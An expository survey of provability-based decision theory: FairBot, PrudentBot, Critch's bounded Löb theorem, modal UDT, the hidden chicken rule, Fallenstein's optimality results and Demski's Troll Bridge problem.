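When A plays FairBot, each gets 0, though both could have gotten 1. FairBot cooperates only with agents whose cooperation is provable, and the chicken rule makes A's action unprovable. Two copies of A avoid this problem because they need only a proof that they act alike.

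### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect and get 2 instead of 1. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault. Their example, admittedly facetious, is a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could "defect" by mutating into something that puts its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. So the person is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a CooperateBot, but nobody thinks they owe the virus cooperation.

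PrudentBot cooperates if two conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA + Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets the condition, because it would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so PA would then be inconsistent. This argument requires Con(PA), which PA alone cannot prove, so PrudentBot needs a stronger theory for its second condition. PrudentBot itself meets the second condition by the same argument. Once PA has established that the second condition is met, only the first is left, and the Löbian argument shows that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself. PrudentBot is also unexploitable if PA is sound.

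The test against a third party is necessary. Barasz and colleagues consider an agent that looks only at what PA can prove about the opponent's action towards it. They prove that if PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, then the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because PA can then also prove that FairBot cooperates in return, so the agent cannot tell the two opponents apart.

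PrudentBot is still not the best agent against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot. These agents also don't solve Slepnev's problem of different payoffs. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot for other games leave the players with an unresolved coordination or bargaining problem.

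### Cooperation with a limit on proof length

FairBot's action, like that of Stiennon's agent, depends on whether a proof of any length exists, so FairBot is not a program that always halts. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a version that always halts. FairBot_k searches all proofs of up to k characters and cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Otherwise it defects. When k is very small, two copies defect because they can't complete any proof. When k is large enough, they cooperate, although one might expect both searches to fail because each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this case, and every one of them either said at first that the copies would defect or reached the right answer by an invalid argument.

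In fact, the copies cooperate once k is large enough. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, here "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy", and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with k. For an efficient proof system, it is enough that f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k. Critch's theorem has this form:

- Suppose the system proves, for all k, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)".
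- Then there is a threshold above which the system proves p(k) for every k.

FairBot_k satisfies the condition with f(k) = k, because it cooperates when it finds a short enough proof.

The proof follows Löb's, but it also has to keep track of proof lengths. It uses a formula L(k) that is equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g(k) grows more slowly than f(k) but faster than the logarithm of k. Löb's steps then give a single proof, of fixed length, that L(k) holds for every k above some bound. To get a proof for a particular k, one adds a line with k written in, and the extra length grows only with the number of digits in k. For large k, the resulting proof of L(k) is shorter than g(k) characters, so p(k) follows. The converse Barcan formula relies on the same added line, but its length matters only here.

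Critch extends the result to different agents. An agent is fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, as long as the proof is within a limit that increases with the length of the opponent's code. If the limits increase fast enough, any two fair agents cooperate once their parameters are large enough.

The result also bears on causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. Suppose two such FairBots run in separate rooms and print their choices at the same time. Neither printout can affect the other, so according to causal decision theory each would gain by printing D. But a FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so neither can get the higher payoff for defecting against a cooperator.

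Nobody has yet worked out how large k has to be for the agents to cooperate, and Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem in *Math for AI safety*. The general question is how much longer the shortest proof of X can be than a given proof of "Prv(X) → X". Critch's theorem also needs a condition that Levine calls "internal domination", which Levine says still has to be established for a specific proof system. The system itself must be able to prove that some length limits in Critch's argument eventually exceed others. As a first step, Levine suggests running the proof search for two explicit agents in a weak system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

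Duclaux and colleagues formalized the theory of bounded agents in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Where an outcome depends on an unresolved question about proof length, their theorem includes that dependence. For their proof system, they also settled the match between FairBot_k and its mirror image with the same limit, which earlier work had left open. Exchanging C and D throughout the code turns each program into the other, so by their exchange theorem the two must choose opposite actions. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the mirror image cooperates. This argument holds for every k and doesn't use Löb's theorem.

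## What later work made of the post's open questions

Stiennon ends the post by asking how the agent should choose among more than two actions, or infinitely many, and what happens if the payoffs are real numbers, the agent is uncertain, or it has to be a program that can run. He also asks for a good definition of "decision problem" and whether there is a theorem that the agent is in some sense optimal. Bounded proof searches, such as those that Duclaux and colleagues formalized, give one kind of agent that can run. Most of the other answers came after Slepnev moved the agents from arithmetic to a simpler logic in 2014.

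Stiennon asks, but doesn't answer, what happens if line 3 requires only a proof that some suitable a > b exist, instead of a proof for two particular numbers. For every world, PA can prove that such numbers exist. If A = C, let a be the actual payoff and b any smaller number. If A = D, let b be the actual payoff and a any larger number. The conditional about the other action has a false premise, so it is true whatever number we pick. If PA + Con(PA) is consistent, the modified agent therefore always takes C, even when C yields 5 and D yields 10.

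### Real payoffs and many actions

Real-valued payoffs also cause trouble in line 3, as *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* pointed out before Stiennon's post. Real numbers have no standard written form, and even a halting oracle can't always tell whether two of them are equal. In the article's solution, the agent spends a limited time searching for proofs that an action pays at least some rational number, then takes the action with the highest such lower bound. It doesn't need the chicken rule. If PA is sound, the bound for the chosen action is true. In Newcomb's problem, once the search is long enough to prove that taking one box pays at least $1,000,000, the agent is sure to get at least that much, so it takes one box.

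A commenter suggested also finding upper bounds on the payoffs and acting once their possible ranges no longer overlap. The reply was that PA might first prove that the agent doesn't take one box, and then that one box pays exactly 0. The agent would then take both boxes, making the first proof correct. A false upper bound can thus stop an agent from taking the action that would expose the error. AlexMennen proposed that Stiennon's agent look for a number between the two payoffs, which also uses an upper bound. But this agent can keep the chicken lines, which block the failure. The proposal also works for real-valued payoffs. If C pays π and D pays 3, the agent can use 3.1.

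One reader suggested replacing the lower-bound agent's time limit with an oracle that goes through all the theorems and reports an error if there is no highest bound. By Löb's theorem, this agent always reports an error. If PA proves that the agent reports an error, then PA proves every bound for every action, so there is no highest bound and the agent does report an error.

To choose among more than two actions, AlexMennen suggested comparing them in pairs and taking one that no other beats. If there are infinitely many, there may be no such action, and the choice can turn into what he called a "name the biggest number" contest.

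### Provability logic

GL, named after Gödel and Löb, is propositional logic with an extra symbol □, where □X means that PA proves X. It adds two axioms, □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y) and Löb's theorem in the form □(□X → X) → □X. It also adds the rule that if GL proves X, it proves □X. The formula ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, means Con(PA).

GL can replace PA here, even though it has no numbers or quantifiers, because it captures everything PA can prove about its own provability in this language. Robert Solovay proved this in 1976 by showing that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence we get by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic.

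GL also makes self-reference easier to handle. If p occurs in F(p) only inside boxes, an algorithm can find a formula X without p such that GL proves X ↔ F(X), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. Encyclopedia.com's article *Provability Logic* gives the example F(p) = ¬□p, whose fixed point is ¬□⊥. So a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is equivalent to Con(PA).

We can work out such definitions with a table of levels, numbered from 0. At each level, □X is true if X is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed statement is true there, even □⊥. GL proves a formula without variables exactly when the formula is true at every level. The value of such a formula eventually stops changing as we go up, and if PA is sound, the final value is the formula's actual truth value.

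Slepnev's first example in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* is the agent A ↔ □(A → U), the one offered chocolate in his slides. The levels give the same answers as the earlier proofs:

| World | Level 0 | Level 1 and above |
|---|---|---|
| **U ↔ A** | A true, U true | A true, U true |
| **U ↔ ¬A** | A true, U false | A false, U true |

In the first world, A → U is a tautology, so A is always true. In the second, A → U is false at level 0, so A is false at every level above. GL proves that this A is equivalent to □⊥, so the agent would say yes only if PA were inconsistent.

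Slepnev notes in the slides that this method makes the agent's choice decidable. This doesn't conflict with the proof that no program computes Stiennon's agent for every world, because that proof used worlds whose payoffs depend on whether a given program halts, and GL can't describe those programs.

### Modal UDT and the hidden chicken rule

Benja Fallenstein, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed Slepnev's idea in a series of posts in late 2014 and early 2015. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to turn a program with an oracle into modal formulas. The agent can prove things about the world but can't run it, so the agent's formulas may mention the world only inside boxes. The world runs the agent, so the world's formulas may mention the agent outside boxes.

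The resulting agent, modal UDT, works for any finite number of actions and outcomes:

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome", take the action and stop.
3. If the search finds nothing, take a default action.

This definition has no chicken rule. Slepnev noted its absence and said he couldn't remember why they had needed it. But the search order has much the same effect, as Benson-Tilsen had found for a similar agent. Soares and Fallenstein explain why in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action, it also proves that this action leads to the best outcome, so the search stops during its first round. It can't stop at that action, because the agent would then take it and PA would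 have proved a falsehood. So it stops at another action that provably leads to the best outcome, and if PA is sound, the agent gets that outcome.

Modal UDT can therefore prove spurious counterfactuals, but only harmless ones. In the five-and-ten problem, if the agent checks the $10 before the $5, PA proves that it takes the $10. PA then proves the spurious counterfactual that taking the $5 would pay $10, but the agent already has the best outcome. Stiennon's agent differs because PA never proves which action it takes.

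In 2023, a LessWrong post proposed the chicken rule again as a fix for spurious counterfactuals. A commenter replied that the rule dated from 2011 and that the modal version doesn't need it. The modal version doesn't need the explicit rule, but its hidden one has similar side effects.

The protection applies only when modal UDT evaluates its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein consider using the same search to judge an agent that always chooses Low, where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. PA proves that this agent doesn't choose Med, so it also proves that if the agent chooses Med, it gets 3. If the search checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

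### Decision problems and an optimality theorem

Fallenstein defines a decision problem as a list of modal formulas, one for each outcome, with slots for the agent's actions. GL must prove that exactly one of the formulas is true. A decision theory is a similar list, with one formula for each action and slots for the outcomes, and these slots must all be inside boxes. The fixed-point theorem then guarantees that every decision theory takes a definite action in every decision problem.

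A problem is provably extensional if GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Fallenstein uses this as a formal definition of a "fair" problem. A problem meets this definition whenever the slots for the agent's actions are all outside boxes.

Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, one can add a true axiom to PA so that modal UDT, searching for proofs in the stronger theory, gets the best outcome available to any agent. The axiom can list which outcome each action leads to. The stronger theory then proves that the best action leads to the best available outcome, so the search stops there at the latest. If it stops earlier, it has found a proof that some other action does at least as well. The agent takes the action in the proof it finds, and because the theory is sound, it gets the proved outcome.

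That axiom gives away the answer, but *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* and a comment under it show that it isn't needed. The paper proves that modal UDT does at least as well as any decision theory whose action and outcome modal UDT's proof system can prove. The comment adds that a strong enough consistency axiom always suffices, because every formula without variables has a constant value from some level on, and the axiom "not □□…□⊥", with n boxes, is true exactly from level n on. With two boxes, the axiom is Con(PA + Con(PA)), which Stiennon's proofs assume. According to another comment, the result should also hold for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

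No single n is enough for every problem. For each decision theory, Fallenstein constructs an "evil" problem, following an earlier informal argument by the LessWrong user drnickbone. The problem contains a formula for what that theory does in it. An agent gets the best outcome if its action differs from the formula's and the second best if it matches. The theory always matches its own formula, so it gets only the second best, while an agent that always takes some other action does better. The problem is still provably extensional, because the formula stays the same whichever agent is playing.

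Suppose modal UDT chooses between two actions, C and D, and checks C first, and that the evil problem for a given version of it pays 10 for acting differently from that version and 5 for acting the same. In its own evil problem, the version using PA takes C at level 0, D at level 1 and C at every level from 2 on, so it takes C and gets 5. The version that adds Con(PA + Con(PA)) can prove this, so it takes D and gets 10, but it has an evil problem of its own. One reader objected that the winning agent isn't wiser, and only knows something that the losing agent's theory cannot prove.

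The theorem doesn't cover problems where someone predicts the agent's action by proof, as FairBot does. Suppose that in one world the agent gets the good outcome if PA proves that it takes C, and in another if PA proves that it doesn't. No modal decision theory succeeds in both. To do so, it would have to take C at every level in the first world and avoid C at every level in the second. But at level 0 every box is true, so the theory takes the same action in both worlds.

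### A problem modal UDT gets wrong

Fallenstein also found a problem where the hidden chicken rule makes the agent give up money. D pays 5. C pays 0 if PA proves that the agent doesn't take C, and 10 otherwise. If PA is sound, any agent that takes C gets 10, because PA can't have proved that it doesn't. But modal UDT takes D when it checks C before D, so it gets only 5.

Let X be the sentence "if I take C, then PA proves that I don't".

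1. Suppose PA proves X. Then PA proves that C pays 0.
2. Suppose the agent also takes C. PA proves that D pays 5, so the search would have stopped at D unless it had already found a proof that C pays 10 or 5.
3. So PA proves two different payoffs for C, and therefore proves that the agent doesn't take C. Steps 1 to 3 show that if PA proves X, then X is true.
4. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves X, and therefore that C pays 0.
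5. If the agent did take C, then by X, PA would have proved a falsehood. So it takes D and gets 5.

Stiennon's agent makes the same mistake, although neither Stiennon nor Fallenstein discusses this case. Let X be "if A = C, then PA proves A = D", and suppose that A = C and that PA proves X. Only line 2 or line 3 can make the agent take C. If line 2 applied, PA proves A = D, as X requires. If line 3 applied, PA proves that C yields some a and D yields some smaller b. If b were not 5, PA could refute A = D, and line 1 would have made the agent take D. So b is 5 and a is more than 5. But PA also proves that C yields 0, so it refutes A = C and proves A = D. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves X, as before. Inside PA, comparing a and b requires the results about numerals from Stiennon's second proof of cooperation. If PA + Con(PA) is consistent, PA doesn't prove A = D, so the agent takes D and gets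 5.

The table of levels shows the same thing for both agents:

| Agent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Modal UDT** | C, pays 0 | D, pays 5 | D, pays 5 |
| **Stiennon's agent** | D, pays 5 | C, pays 0 | D, pays 5 |

Each agent takes C at only one level. For Stiennon's agent, the second chicken line applies at that level, and a proof that the agent takes D also makes C yield 0.

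The agent's default, D, doesn't explain the failure, because the agent also fails with the labels swapped, so that C pays 5 and D pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take D, in which case D pays 0. Suppose PA proves "if A = D, then PA proves A = C". Then PA proves that D pays 0 and C pays 5, which is enough for line 3. So the agent can take D only through line 1, when PA proves A = C. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove the conditional, and the agent takes C by line 3 and gets 5.

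Fallenstein considered whether such a failure might be acceptable. Every decision theory fails its own evil problem, and modal UDT can solve this one with a stronger proof system. If Con(PA) is added as an axiom, modal UDT takes C and gets 10. But the problem can be rewritten to refer to proofs in the stronger system, and modal UDT then fails again.

The more serious objection comes from the test in *Third-person counterfactuals*. By this test, an action leads to an outcome if PA proves that taking the action implies the outcome and doesn't prove that the agent avoids the action. Otherwise the test gives no answer. For the agent that always chooses Low, it gives no answer about High or Med, which is better than a wrong answer. It also gives no answer when C is rewarded only if PA is consistent and D only if PA is inconsistent, so it is no surprise if PA-based modal UDT chooses badly there.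 In an evil problem, the theory would have matched its own formula whatever it did, so a different action would not have helped.

In Fallenstein's problem, the test gives an answer for both actions, and modal UDT takes the action that the test rates higher. PA proves that C yields 0 and doesn't refute C, so there is no sign of an error. This failure is harder to excuse than the others because the agent's method for working out what C would yield gives a definite but false answer.

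### Reasoning under uncertainty

Sam Eisenstat found a version that doesn't mention the agent's choice inside a proof. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, one action yields 5, and the other yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. An agent that reasons in PA proves that the second action yields 0, as if taking it would make PA inconsistent. Eisenstat offered this as a counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture about using proof lengths to tell which conditionals are genuine counterfactuals.

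Demski retells the problem in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge and get 10, or stay away and get 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent proves that crossing pays −10 and stays away. Demski accepts its decision because it can't prove that PA is consistent, but thinks it should therefore be unsure what crossing would do, rather than certain that the bridge would blow up.

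The agent also makes the wrong decision in the version with probabilities. It gives probability 0 to anything it can refute. If it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses, which is a form of the chicken rule, and it has a matching rule for not crossing. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays away if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing has a payoff of −10. Then its expected payoff for crossing is −10, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the payoff would in fact be −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent proves that crossing has a payoff of −10, and it stays away. It would stay away even if the payoff from an explosion were only −0.000001, and however unlikely it thought an inconsistency was.

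Experience doesn't necessarily help. Demski describes a learning agent that sometimes crosses at random and faces a troll that also punishes random crossings. The agent may cross safely for a long time, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing.

A commenter thought the original reasoning was sane, because to cross, the agent must have proved itself consistent, which only an inconsistent agent can do. Demski replied with an analogy to chess, where a player working out what a move would lead to shouldn't assume that only a mad player would make it, and then expect to play the rest of the game badly. That assumption could rule out a good move just because the player wasn't going to make it. But Demski doesn't propose dropping the chicken rule, because spurious proofs are a much more common problem than troll bridges.

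More recent work tends to build the counterfactuals into the model. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents that are part of their environment can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but the definition of equilibrium assumes an agreed method for working out what would happen if an agent acted differently. Duclaux and colleagues give their programs a probability distribution over the opponent's code, which deals with uncertainty about the other player but leaves open how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it can't prove.
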